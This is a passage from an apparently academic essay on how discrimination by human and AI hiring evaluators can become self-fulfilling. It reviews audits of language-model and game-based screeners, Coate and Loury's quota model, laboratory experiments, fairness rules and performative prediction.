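A low expectation becomes self-fulfilling only if an evaluator rewards skill less reliably in one group, members of that group notice and invest less, and the evaluator learns from the result. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but rarely together and mostly with human evaluators. The best evidence on AI is about how screening systems treat different groups. But most of these studies measure how often a system accepts people from each group, whereas the decision to invest depends on how much being qualified raises the chance of acceptance (Δ).

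### Which groups language models favour

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 language models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They built candidate profiles from public labour-market data and measured how much stated qualifications, gender, race and disability status each affected the models' hiring decisions. Twenty of the models had been through *post-training*, in which developers train a model further on selected examples so that it follows instructions and human norms. The other nine had been trained only on ordinary text.

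The post-trained models favoured women and Black candidates, and put disabled candidates at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues compared these effects with those from earlier experiments, in which researchers sent matched applications to human employers:

| Positive decisions, compared with otherwise identical candidates | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
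| Black compared with White candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The models differed on disability. The advantage for women was about as large as the effect of an extra year of education.

To find out where these effects came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. The models had hardly responded to qualifications before post-training either, and the weights on qualifications also became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only somewhat, and the disability penalty shrank.

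The examples used in post-training may explain why disability is different. In the safety examples for Olmo 3, the only model family in the sample with fully open training data, texts that support a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This is a correlation, and retraining a model on more balanced examples could test the explanation.

### Whether skill pays equally

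By a rough calculation, the penalty in the language models is too small to change the decision of the data analyst in the first example, but the one among human employers is large enough. She had an 80% chance of getting the job with the course and a 30% chance without it. If a language model accepts 6% fewer people from her group, whether or not they are qualified, her chances fall to about 75% and 28%. The course still adds 47 points, worth €4,700, so she still pays €4,000 for it. If both chances fall by 41%, as they might with the human employers in the disability experiments, the course adds less than 30 points, worth less than €3,000, and she skips it.

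Wang and colleagues also measured the return to qualifications directly. The post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, and gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same work experience. When a profile left out work experience, which also hid the candidate's general skills, the models marked down all three groups. This resembles Phelps's model, in which an employer with little information about a person relies on beliefs about the person's group. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' assumptions about the groups are accurate.

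Both effects give members of these groups more reason to have qualifications and to show them. If such models screened a whole labour market and applicants knew how they behaved, the theory would predict that these groups would invest more in qualifications. However, the profiles stated each candidate's qualifications exactly. In a real market, Δ also depends on how reliably skilled people produce convincing applications.

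*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tests more simply whether skill helps candidates. It uses pairs of résumés for the same job, one of which lists more of the qualifications in the job advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 96% of pairs. It picked the worse one at most 4% of the time, so the better-qualified candidate's chance of being picked was at least 92 percentage points higher. Larger and newer models generally did better. Models made more mistakes when the résumés were more alike, so a large advantage in qualifications was almost certain to help a candidate, while a small one was less reliable. When qualifications were equal, some models also favoured women and Black candidates in certain occupations, such as software engineering.

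### An AI tool and recruiters judging the same applicants

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with a commercial AI tool. In 2024 the researchers advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States on behalf of an organisation, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants to an asynchronous interview, in which people record their answers without talking to anyone. Both the AI tool and professional recruiters scored the 1,019 completed interviews.

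The tool scored women and non-Asian racial minorities higher than the recruiters did, and scored men and White and Asian applicants lower. In shortlists based on the tool's scores, the share of women was over ten percentage points higher and the share of applicants from those minorities was over seven points higher.

The tool's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' careers a year later, including whether they had a job and how senior it was. This may matter more for the theory than the shortlists do, because an evaluator that judges people more accurately can give them more reason to become skilled. The recruiters tended to bunch their scores together and to let the first answer influence how they marked the rest, and both habits make it harder to tell strong candidates from weak ones.

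But getting a job depends on other employers' decisions and doesn't show how well someone works. More than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used the platform at the time, so some applicants may have faced the same tool again when they applied elsewhere. In that case, its scores were partly predicting its own later scores.

### One screener for many employers

An applicant whose skill counts for little with one employer can usually try another. This helps less if the other employer uses the same evaluator.

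Suppose a group is in the low equilibrium of the three-score example, where employers accept only people with an A, and each person can apply to two employers. If each employer runs its own test, a qualified person has a 64% chance of getting at least one A, and an unqualified person still has no chance. Investing now raises a person's chance of being accepted by 64 points instead of 40, so 64% of the group invests. That is above the tipping belief of 50%, so employers profit from accepting people with a B too, and the low equilibrium disappears. If both employers use the same test result, the second application adds nothing, so investing still adds 40 points and 40% of the group invests.

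Sharing an evaluator can also help. When employers accept B, two separate tests give an unqualified person two chances of a lucky B. Her chance of at least one offer rises from 20% to 36%, so the gap between her chance and a qualified person's narrows from 80 percentage points to 64. With a shared test, the gap stays at 80. In this example, a shared evaluator helps a group stay in the high equilibrium but also makes it harder for a group to leave the low one.

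*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company interviews the same candidates and no company interviews the others. Some of the same researchers later studied a real market in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), using data on 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics.

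Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from other people in its database by how they play the games. It then uses the model to decide which applicants to recommend. It turns down 42% of applications on average, and employers are unlikely to consider those any further.

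Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. US regulators use a rule of thumb that flags a selection process if one group's rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. These figures pass easily, but US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. The vendor's published analysis had combined all positions, which hides such differences.

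The models never saw an applicant's race. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also pointed out that the models learn from each firm's existing workforce, which may not be very diverse. Unlike the language models, these game-based tools put Black applicants at a disadvantage in some jobs. The direction of any bias seems to depend on the system and the job, so a finding about one kind of AI screener may not apply to another.

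The models also rejected some people for every position they applied to. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Some employers used the same model, but this explains few of the cases. More often, different models used the same record of an applicant's games, which pymetrics reuses for 330 days.

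Bommasani and colleagues then used 495 models to score nearly 1,000 of the applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But if people applied at random to positions like those they had actually applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%. They would need ten if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment overlapped no more than chance would predict. This supports the idea that a common vendor causes the overlap, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the people whom every model rejected may have been poorly suited to all the jobs.

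The data also can't show how much skill raised anyone's chances, because nobody knows which applicants were qualified. But one of the games measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and a course in data analysis is unlikely to change how someone plays it. If an employer relies on such games at the first stage, the course may do little to help the data analyst pass it, and she couldn't avoid the games by applying to other employers that use the same vendor.

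### Leaving instead of investing

Applicants can also respond to an evaluator by dropping out. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, about 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview. The rate was 17 percentage points lower with a live online interview and 45 points lower with an asynchronous one. Only 94 people were in the live group, so that figure is less precise. The asynchronous interview also deterred highly qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete it. In a separate survey experiment with over 600 people, participants expected more competition in an asynchronous interview, because they thought an employer would invite more candidates, and they considered the process less fair.

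*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) isolated the effect of the evaluator in an online experiment. Participants wrote an application and decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements. A human decided alone, ChatGPT decided alone, the human decided with ChatGPT's advice, or ChatGPT decided with the human's advice. The best applications in each group earned a high payoff, and people who didn't apply got a smaller, guaranteed one. Compared with a human deciding alone, applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men when ChatGPT decided alone. They also fell when the human and ChatGPT worked together.

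Irlenbusch and colleagues had the evaluators score every application, submitted or not, which let them check whether the people who didn't apply were those with low scores. Women who disliked competition got the best scores of any subgroup from ChatGPT, but they underestimated their chances and applied least often. The theory assumes that people know roughly what the evaluator rewards, and these women did not. The experiment also varied whether evaluators could see an applicant's gender. This didn't affect who applied, although it should have mattered to anyone who expected discrimination.

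In earlier field experiments, by contrast, Avery and co-authors found that AI assessment narrowed the gender gap in completed applications. Survey answers suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. Irlenbusch and colleagues object that applicants may have been responding to what they inferred about the employer from its use of AI. The effect on women's applications could therefore depend on how a company presents its system.

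Dropping out can produce a self-fulfilling loop without anyone becoming less skilled. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in a group are qualified, which in the three-score example is enough for the employer to accept B. If an unpleasant interview drives away half of the qualified people, who have other options, and a fifth of the unqualified, the employer is left with 300 qualified and 320 unqualified applicants. Only 48% are qualified, so it stops accepting B, which gives qualified people another reason not to apply.

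*A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (Gu and Norman, 2020) describes a related loop among job seekers. In the model, the same share of men and women are qualified, and their skills never change. Qualified workers can accept an ordinary job or wait for one that uses their skills. If qualified women accept ordinary jobs, a smaller share of the women still looking are qualified. Firms with skilled jobs then demand a better interview performance from women, which makes waiting less worthwhile for them. Women end up with worse jobs although they are as skilled as men, so a study that looked only for differences in skill would miss the discrimination.

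### When a low opinion reduces effort

The best evidence that an evaluator's attitude changes how hard people work comes from French supermarkets. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) followed cashiers who worked with different managers on different days. The cashiers were new recruits on six-month trial contracts at 34 shops, according to *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their schedules were close to random, so the researchers could compare the same cashier under different managers. They measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or pictures.

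On days with a biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' performance did not suffer this way. Glover and colleagues think the likely reason is that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

Across all their shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, but minority cashiers did better than majority cashiers on days with unbiased managers. Suppose, for example, that majority cashiers always score 100, while minority cashiers score 110 with unbiased managers and 90 with biased ones. If each kind of manager supervises half the shifts, both groups average 100, and a company that compared only the averages would see no sign of a problem.

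The published version, *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), suggests how the loop might continue. If the company expects minority cashiers to underperform under biased managers, it may hire only those good enough to make up for it, and the results are consistent with such a higher standard. This would be much of the loop in a real workplace, but it differs from Coate and Loury's model in two ways. The cashiers changed their effort from day to day, which is far easier than spending years acquiring a skill. The effect also seems to have come from how managers behaved towards them, not from a calculation of what effort would earn, and an AI system that screens applications has no such daily contact with anyone.

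Psychologists have studied similar effects in schools since Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils about to make rapid progress. In fact, they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained about four IQ points more than the others, and most of the difference was in the two youngest year groups.

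Later work found smaller effects. In 1984, Raudenbush combined the results of 18 such experiments and found almost no effect on IQ when teachers had known their pupils for more than about two weeks. Jussim and Harber reviewed 35 years of research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005) and concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils, but that the effects are usually small and may be more likely to fade than to build up. Expectations may predict results mainly because teachers judge pupils accurately. Jussim and Harber also thought that the effects could be strong for pupils from stigmatised groups, the people the theory of statistical discrimination is mainly about.

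An accurate expectation can still be part of a self-fulfilling loop, as it is in Coate and Loury's model. A teacher who correctly expects little of a pupil in September may be seeing the effects of earlier teachers' expectations. But the research counts against the idea that any low expectation will greatly reduce a person's performance. Raudenbush's result also suggests that labels matter most when the person judging has little other information. An employer or AI system looking at an application for the first time is closer to that situation than a teacher in the middle of the year.

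### Neal's objection

The theory can explain a real inequality between groups only if the disadvantaged group has weaker incentives to become skilled. The economist Derek Neal has argued that Black Americans have had stronger incentives than White Americans. Gu and Norman cite his work as evidence against the standard models of statistical discrimination.

A group can face discrimination at every level of skill and still have a stronger incentive to become skilled. Suppose unskilled Black workers earn 60 and unskilled White workers earn 80, while skilled Black workers earn 95 and skilled White workers earn 100. Black workers earn less in both cases, but becoming skilled raises their pay by 35, compared with 20 for White workers. In Arrow's example, the group with the lower expectation gained less from becoming skilled, 30 compared with 60 for the other group.

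Neal (2005), in *Why Has Black-White Skill Convergence Stopped?*, reports that gaps in test scores and education between young Black and White Americans shrank for most of the 20th century but stopped shrinking in the late 1980s. He examines discrimination against skilled Black workers as one possible cause. But a low reward for skill can't explain the gaps if skill raises Black workers' pay more than it raises White workers' pay.

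This is a serious problem for the theory as an account of racial inequality in the United States, but less of one for the mechanism itself. That is because employers can see education on a CV, whereas in Coate and Loury's model people underinvest in skills that employers can't observe directly. Gu and Norman have the same reservation about women, who now get more education than men although the standard models predict that they would invest less. They also cite the French cashiers as evidence for the theory.

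Neal's objection is a reason to measure the return to skill in each group when studying AI evaluators, instead of inferring it from the acceptance rate. The audit by Wang and colleagues supports this, since the language models gave disabled candidates more credit for general skills but still selected them less often. Someone who knew only the acceptance rates would probably have guessed that these candidates got less credit for skill.

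### The untested step

No study has yet shown that people acquire less skill because an AI evaluator rewards their group's skill less reliably. We therefore don't know whether an evaluator's low estimate of a group would reduce that group's skill, and so be confirmed when the evaluator retrains on its applicants.

A test of this has to give one group a weaker incentive to become qualified, not just worse treatment. Suppose an algorithm hires 90% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in one group, and 75% and 5% in the other. The second group does worse, but becoming qualified raises the chance of being hired by 70 percentage points in both, so the theory predicts equal investment if costs and rewards are the same. People in the second group might still invest more, to make up for the worse treatment they expect, or less, because they are more likely to pay for training and not get the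 job. Neither result would show how people respond to a weaker incentive.

An experiment could instead give two groups the same overall chance of being hired but different incentive gaps. An algorithm could accept, for example, 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified people in one group, and 65% and 45% in the other. If half of each group were qualified at the start, it would accept 55% of each, but training would raise a person's chance of being hired by 50 percentage points in the first group and only 20 in the second. Participants would decide whether to pay for training that really improved their performance, and the algorithm would retrain on the results after each round. If the second group invested more than its smaller incentive justified, the loop would be weaker than the theory predicts, but it might not disappear. In the low equilibrium of the three-score example, for instance,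 the number of people who invest would have to rise by more than a quarter before the employer accepted B.

The experiment would also have to vary what participants know. Telling them the exact rates would show whether they respond to a weaker incentive. Letting them see only who was hired in earlier rounds would be more realistic, and would show whether they can detect the difference in incentives. The two groups' acceptance rates start out equal, so they wouldn't reveal this difference at first. Participants would have to compare trained and untrained people within the second group to find out that training helps less there, and few real applicants can make that comparison.

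## What can move a group out of the low equilibrium

No one can escape the low equilibrium alone, so a remedy has to change the situation for many employers or applicants at once. It can change employers' beliefs, the cost or reward of skill, the test, or the rule employers must follow.

### Getting past the tipping belief

In the three-score example, a group at 40% only has to get above the tipping belief of 50%. It then moves to 80% by itself, and the remedy can end. Any of these changes would be enough:

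| Change | Size needed | Information needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers promise to accept B | More than a quarter of people with a B | Applicants must know before they decide | Applicants don't believe it, or only one employer does it |
| Investing becomes cheaper | All costs fall by more than a fifth | Who has really invested | The money pays for courses that teach nothing |
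| Group members get a bonus when hired | More than a quarter of the job's value | Who got the job | No one in the group can get the job |
| Employers get a bonus for each hire from the group | Between a third of the gain from a good hire and three times that gain | Who got the job | A larger bonus leads employers to accept everyone |
| A better test | More than 60% of qualified people score A | Which tasks only skilled people can do | People learn to imitate the skill |

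A promise costs employers the least of these, because they earn more from the start if every applicant knows about it in advance. They have to keep it for only one cohort if they judge the group by its latest members, or for three cohorts if they judge it by all its members and a tenth of them are replaced each year.

A subsidy works only if it is large enough. One that cuts costs by 15% raises the share of the group that invests to 47%, but employers still reject B, and the share returns to 40% when the subsidy ends. Coate and Loury find the same for small subsidies in their general model. They leave out direct subsidies for investment because an authority can't observe the kinds of investment they have in mind, such as how hard someone studied at school. But it can see who got a job and pay those people a bonus.

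Coate and Loury generally prefer subsidizing workers over subsidizing employers. A subsidy for workers makes skill more valuable whatever the pass mark is, while a large subsidy for employers can lower the pass mark so far that skill hardly matters. Neither works if employers accept no one from the group. Applicants then have no chance of earning their subsidy, and employers either keep rejecting everyone or, if their subsidy is large enough, accept everyone. Coate and Loury think only a quota could help in that case. If the evaluator retrains, a large subsidy can also make the system cycle, as Liu and colleagues show in a simulation.

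A better test works even if no one knows which group an applicant belongs to, and it can be temporary. If 65% of qualified people scored A, 65% of the group would invest. Someone with a B would then have a 76% chance of being qualified, so employers would accept B as well. Investment would rise to 80% and stay there even if employers later went back to the old test.

### How a quota can reduce skill

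A quota sets how many people employers must accept from a group, but not which ones. Coate and Loury study a rule that requires employers to accept the same share of each group. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of the other are qualified, and employers accept 84% of the first group. Accepting everyone with an A or a B from the second group would bring them to only 52% of it. To reach 84%, they also have to accept two thirds of the people with a C, none of whom are qualified.

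An unqualified person in the second group now has a 73% chance of getting the job, and a qualified person is certain to get it. The incentive gap shrinks from 40 points to 27, so only 27% of the next cohort invests. Employers then have to accept even more people with a C. The share they accept is

α = (0.8 − π) / (1 − π),

and the qualification rate of the next cohort is

0.8 × (1 − α) = 0.16 / (1 − π).

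The rate falls from 40% to 27%, then to 22%, and settles at 20%. It stops changing when π(1 − π) = 0.16, which is true at 20% and at 80%. Only 20% is stable, so even a group that started at 79% would fall to 20%.

Coate and Loury call this outcome a *patronizing equilibrium*. Employers correctly believe that fewer members of the group are qualified, so they meet the quota by holding the group to a lower standard, and the lower standard keeps their belief correct. The quota has to be permanent to protect the group's jobs, because if it ends, employers go back to accepting only people with an A and the group returns to 40%.

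Members of the group still gain from the quota. Under it, 84% of them get the job, compared with 16% before, and their average payoff after investment costs is 0.82, higher than the 0.52 they would get in the high equilibrium. Employers lose 1,720 for every 1,000 applicants from the group. The case against this quota is therefore that it reduces skill and can never be withdrawn.

### When a quota succeeds

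Employers can also meet the quota by rejecting people with a B from the other group. Suppose the low group makes up 150 of every 1,000 applicants. To bring the acceptance rates one percentage point closer, employers can accept 1.5 more people with a C from the low group, which lowers their payoff by 4.5, or reject 8.5 people with a B from the other group, which lowers it by 5.9. Accepting people with a C lowers the payoff less as long as the low group makes up less than 18.75% of applicants.

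If the low group makes up a quarter of applicants, the quota moves it out of the low equilibrium. Employers accept everyone with a B from the low group but only 38% of those with a B from the other group, so they accept 52% of each group overall. In the next cohort, 80% of the low group and 55% of the other group invest. The groups then take turns being behind, with a smaller gap each time, until 80% of both groups invest and the quota is no longer needed. The other group is temporarily worse off.

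Coate and Loury's general result depends on how many members of a group employers accept at each pass mark, once people have adjusted their investment. A higher pass mark excludes some people directly, but it can also lead more people to invest. If the direct effect is always stronger, employers can equalise acceptance rates only by using the same pass mark for both groups, so the quota must succeed. If the effect on investment is stronger over some range of pass marks, two different pass marks can produce the same acceptance rate. A patronizing equilibrium then exists for some payoffs, provided the disadvantaged group is small enough. In the three-score example, employers accept 84% of a group whether they reject everyone with a C or accept three quarters of the people with a C.

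As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect a quota to succeed when the test is a poor indicator of who has acquired the skill, or when the average worker would not find the skill worth acquiring even with the strongest incentives. They also warn that preferences can do harm even when there is no false stereotype. If one group finds the skill harder to acquire because of worse schooling, and employers already use fairly lenient pass marks for both groups, even a modest preference for the disadvantaged group widens the skill gap.

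A target below full equality can work even when full equality doesn't. Suppose employers in the three-score example only have to accept at least 52% of the low group. They accept everyone with an A or a B, 80% of the next cohort invests, and employers then exceed the target by choice. Any minimum between about 25% and 75% eventually brings the group to 80% investment, however small the group is. Below that range, employers accept too few people with a B to encourage investment, and above it they have to accept too many people with a C. An authority has to know roughly how the test sorts people to choose a good target, and it can't learn that from hiring rates alone.

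### Quotas in the laboratory

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, tested the theory by having volunteers play workers while a computer played the employers. The results mostly agreed with the theory where it predicts that a quota will remove the stereotype, but the volunteers did not behave as predicted where it predicts a patronizing equilibrium.

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, ran a similar experiment with 90 volunteers and also removed the quota. In each round, a volunteer learned what it would cost to invest, between 0 and 100 points, and decided whether to do so. The better job was worth an extra 100 points. The instructions mentioned neither groups nor quotas, so volunteers experienced the quota only as a change in their chances. They played 10 rounds before the quota, 15 with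 it and 10 after it, in one of three versions:

| Predicted effect of the quota | Before: predicted / observed | During: predicted / observed | After: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the stereotype | 10% / 45% | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% |
| Patronizes, but raises investment | 10% / 41% | 20% / 36% | 10% / 31% |
| Patronizes and lowers investment | 40% / 59% | 20% / 46% | 40% / 48% |

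The last version has the same investment rates as the three-score example. Investment tended to decline over time anyway, which may explain the fall from 59% to 46%. When Feltovich and colleagues allowed for this decline, introducing the quota had no significant effect. Removing it did increase investment, as the theory predicts, so the evidence that quotas discourage effort is mixed.

Volunteers also invested more than predicted in every version. In the three-score example, an employer that saw 59% of a group investing would start accepting B. But before the quota, the computer used the same standard whatever the volunteers did. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a quota, but not whether the low equilibrium would have lasted without one.

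In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) randomly assigned 268 participants to be firms, green workers or purple workers. In each round, a worker decided whether to pay for training while a firm, which knew only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. Training paid off only for workers who were hired, and hiring paid off only if the worker had trained. For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers three times as much as green workers. Training then cost both groups the same, but over the next ten rounds firms still hired 57% of purple workers, compared with 87% of green workers. In three of the 15 sessions, equal costs alone removed any clear difference in hiring.

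In the other 12 sessions, Dianat and colleagues then paid firms a subsidy for hiring purple workers and later withdrew it:

| Subsidy for each purple worker hired | Hired before | Hired during | Hired after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 52% | 70% | 42% |
| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 53% | 86% | 47% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 66% | 98% | 76% |

With the 900-token subsidy, a firm earned more by hiring a purple worker whether or not the worker had trained, but the effect disappeared when the subsidy ended. The 20-round subsidy did somewhat better, but the increase from 66% to 76% was not statistically significant. Firms still hired 94% of green workers.

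Firms' beliefs help explain this. Without a subsidy, hiring was worthwhile only if a firm thought the worker was at least 67% likely to have trained. The 200-token subsidy lowered that threshold to 50%. During the 10-round subsidy, firms' average estimate for purple workers rose from 49% to 58%, which justified hiring them only while the subsidy lasted. During the 20-round subsidy, it rose from 66% to 87%, and it was still 83% afterwards.

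In Baek and Makhdoumi's model a short, strong push works best, but in this experiment duration mattered more than strength. One reason may be that participants saw running averages of all earlier rounds, including those in which purple workers had faced higher costs. An AI system that keeps training on old records could be just as slow to reflect a change. This experiment can't show whether subsidies patronize workers, because workers who were sure of being hired had the strongest reason to train, whereas in Coate and Loury's model they would have had no reason to.

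### A quota only for entry-level jobs

Hu and Chen propose restricting the quota to an entry-level market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms hire whoever has a good enough record. Hu and Chen assume that the groups have the same abilities, but that a poor reputation leaves a group's members with fewer resources and opportunities, which makes it harder for them to acquire skills.

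The quota leads firms to set a lower entry standard for the disadvantaged group, so they hire equally able people from both groups. As more of the disadvantaged group do well at work, its reputation improves and its next cohort finds it easier to invest. The two standards converge until firms meet the quota without trying. Hu and Chen prove that this process leads to a single stable outcome in which the groups are equal. They also prove that, if demand for skilled workers is high enough to keep their pay at its maximum, this outcome is better for some people and worse for no one than the unequal outcomes without a quota.

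Firms in this model can see how much each applicant has invested, so the quota doesn't lead them to patronize the disadvantaged group. They still reject members of that group who haven't invested enough, and later employers reward only those who perform well. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a noisy score and may have to fill the quota with people who failed the test.

Hu and Chen's proposed quota needs a good measure of investment at entry and reliable records of performance afterwards. They suggest that algorithms could handle long work histories that would overwhelm a human recruiter. The quota could fail if applicants can fake the measure of investment, if later employers ignore entry-level records, or if something other than the group's reputation keeps the group's investment costs high.

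### When employers have to invest too

Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, consider workplaces where some workers can do well only if the employer makes changes, such as offering flexible hours. Neither side knows who on the other side has invested. Workers who expect a hostile workplace don't invest or apply, so employers have little reason to improve it.

This can keep a group in a low equilibrium even if employers think equally well of both groups. Craig and Fryer suggest this may have happened after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, if employers stopped discriminating but Black workers had good reason not to trust them. In one of their numerical examples, the tipping point is where a third of workers and a third of employers invest. Both rates rise to 100% if they start slightly above that point and fall to zero if they start slightly below it.

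Remedies that target only employers or only applicants can fail. Employers can satisfy a rule requiring equal job offers if no one from the group applies. The rule can also give employers less reason to attract applicants from the group, if it forces them to offer jobs to many people they consider unqualified. If the rule instead requires equal hiring and no one from the group applies, employers can comply only by hiring no one from the other group either. A wage subsidy may persuade people to apply to bad workplaces, which gives employers less reason to improve them. Employers also have less reason to adapt a workplace for a small group when the cost is the same however many people benefit.

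Craig and Fryer propose "investment insurance". The government assesses workers itself and offers to hire those who seem qualified but don't get a job offer. It gives employers a similar guarantee that investing in their workplaces will pay off. Each side can then invest without relying on the other to do so. In their model, no other policy does better. But the government needs evidence about workers and workplaces that is nearly as good as the evidence workers and employers have about each other. If workers can game its assessment, it will end up hiring people who only appear qualified.

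Craig and Fryer cite Year Up and Per Scholas, two US training programmes that work with both young people and employers, as suggestive evidence. In randomised evaluations, participants earned about 30% more than the control group, compared with an average effect of 9.3% in 207 other evaluations of training programmes. The difference may have other causes, such as better training, and Craig and Fryer call the evidence preliminary.

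### Regulating the evaluator's own estimates

The simplest rule would require employers to treat people with the same test result alike, whatever their group. Coate and Loury rejected this rule because a regulator would have to see everything an employer used in each decision. With an AI system, a regulator can at least inspect the estimated probability that each applicant is qualified. *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) uses these estimates in a rule that doesn't patronize people. The evaluator must accept the same share of *qualified* people in each group, as calculated from its own estimates.

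In the three-score example, employers accept all the qualified people in the high group and 40% of those in the low group. They can make these true positive rates equal by accepting everyone with a B from the low group. They have no reason to accept anyone with a C, since none of those people are qualified and accepting them wouldn't change the rate. Both groups then face the same incentive gap of 0.8, and 80% of each invests.

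However, equal treatment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. As with a shared model, employers will reject B from both groups if the low group makes up more than three quarters of applicants.

The rule also depends on the evaluator's estimates being correct. Suppose 40% of the low group is qualified but the evaluator believes that only 20% is. If it accepts only people with an A, it calculates a true positive rate of 51% instead of 40%. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) proposes a "mistaken identity" rule that avoids this problem. The system estimates each applicant's probability of being qualified as if she belonged to each group in turn, then averages the results. The employer must apply one pass mark to these averages. In the three-score example, a member of the high group with a B has a 92% probability of being qualified and a member of the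 low group with a B has a 67% probability, so everyone with a B is assigned about 79%.

Zhu proves that both rules leave only equilibria in which the groups face the same standard, and that mistaken identity still works when the evaluator is biased about a group. However, the system needs data on applicants' groups while it is learning. Suppose applicants whose references call them "wonderful" are more likely to be qualified. The word might describe real ability, or referees might use it mainly for a group whose members are more likely to be qualified because employers favour them. Zhu shows that without data on group membership these two situations can look identical, so no rule can be right for both. Mistaken identity treats applicants with the same features alike, but it relies on estimates that take race into account, and Zhu considers it unclear whether the US Supreme Court would allow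 that after its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

Mistaken identity also assumes that the features that reveal skill mean the same thing in every group. In the earlier university example, the same SAT score can mean different things for blue and orange students, so averaging across groups would misjudge some of them. The regulator must also see the estimates that determine who gets the job. Zhu's model doesn't cover an employer with private information about applicants, such as a manager's impression from an interview.

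## Accuracy, profit or skill: what the evaluator is built to maximise

Most of the remedies above change the employer's costs, its test or the rules it has to follow, but a designer could also change its aim. The employers in the three-score example maximise profit. A screening system could instead be built to make as few mistakes as possible, or to get as many people as possible to become skilled. If people didn't respond to the system, maximising accuracy and maximising profit would differ only in the weight given to each kind of mistake. Because people do respond, the aim also determines what kind of population the designer prefers.

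### Models that change what they predict

Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if using it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) formalised the idea mathematically, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed. For example, a navigation app that sends many drivers down the fastest road makes that road slower. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the prediction is wrong, so a district that judged its system only by accuracy would count each pupil it had helped to graduate as a prediction error.

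Let m stand for a model and D(m) for the population that results from using it. Loss(m, D(m′)) is then the average loss of model m on the population that model m′ produces. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the population it produces itself:

m_S minimises Loss(m, D(m_S)).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model faces its own population:

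m_O minimises Loss(m, D(m)).

In the three-score example, the employer's loss is its payoff with the sign reversed. These are its payoffs per 1,000 applicants:

| Rule | On the population that "A only" produces (40% qualified) | On the population that "A and B" produces (80% qualified) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | 160 | 320 |
| Accept A and B | 40 | 680 |

Both rules are stable because each is the better one in its own column. Accepting A and B is the only optimal rule, since 680 is more than 160. An employer can confirm from its own records that its rule is stable, but not that it is optimal.

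Retraining leads to stable models, as in Liu and colleagues' loop. Perdomo and co-authors proved that it always converges to a single stable model if people respond weakly enough. In the form given by Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, the condition is

ε × L < γ,

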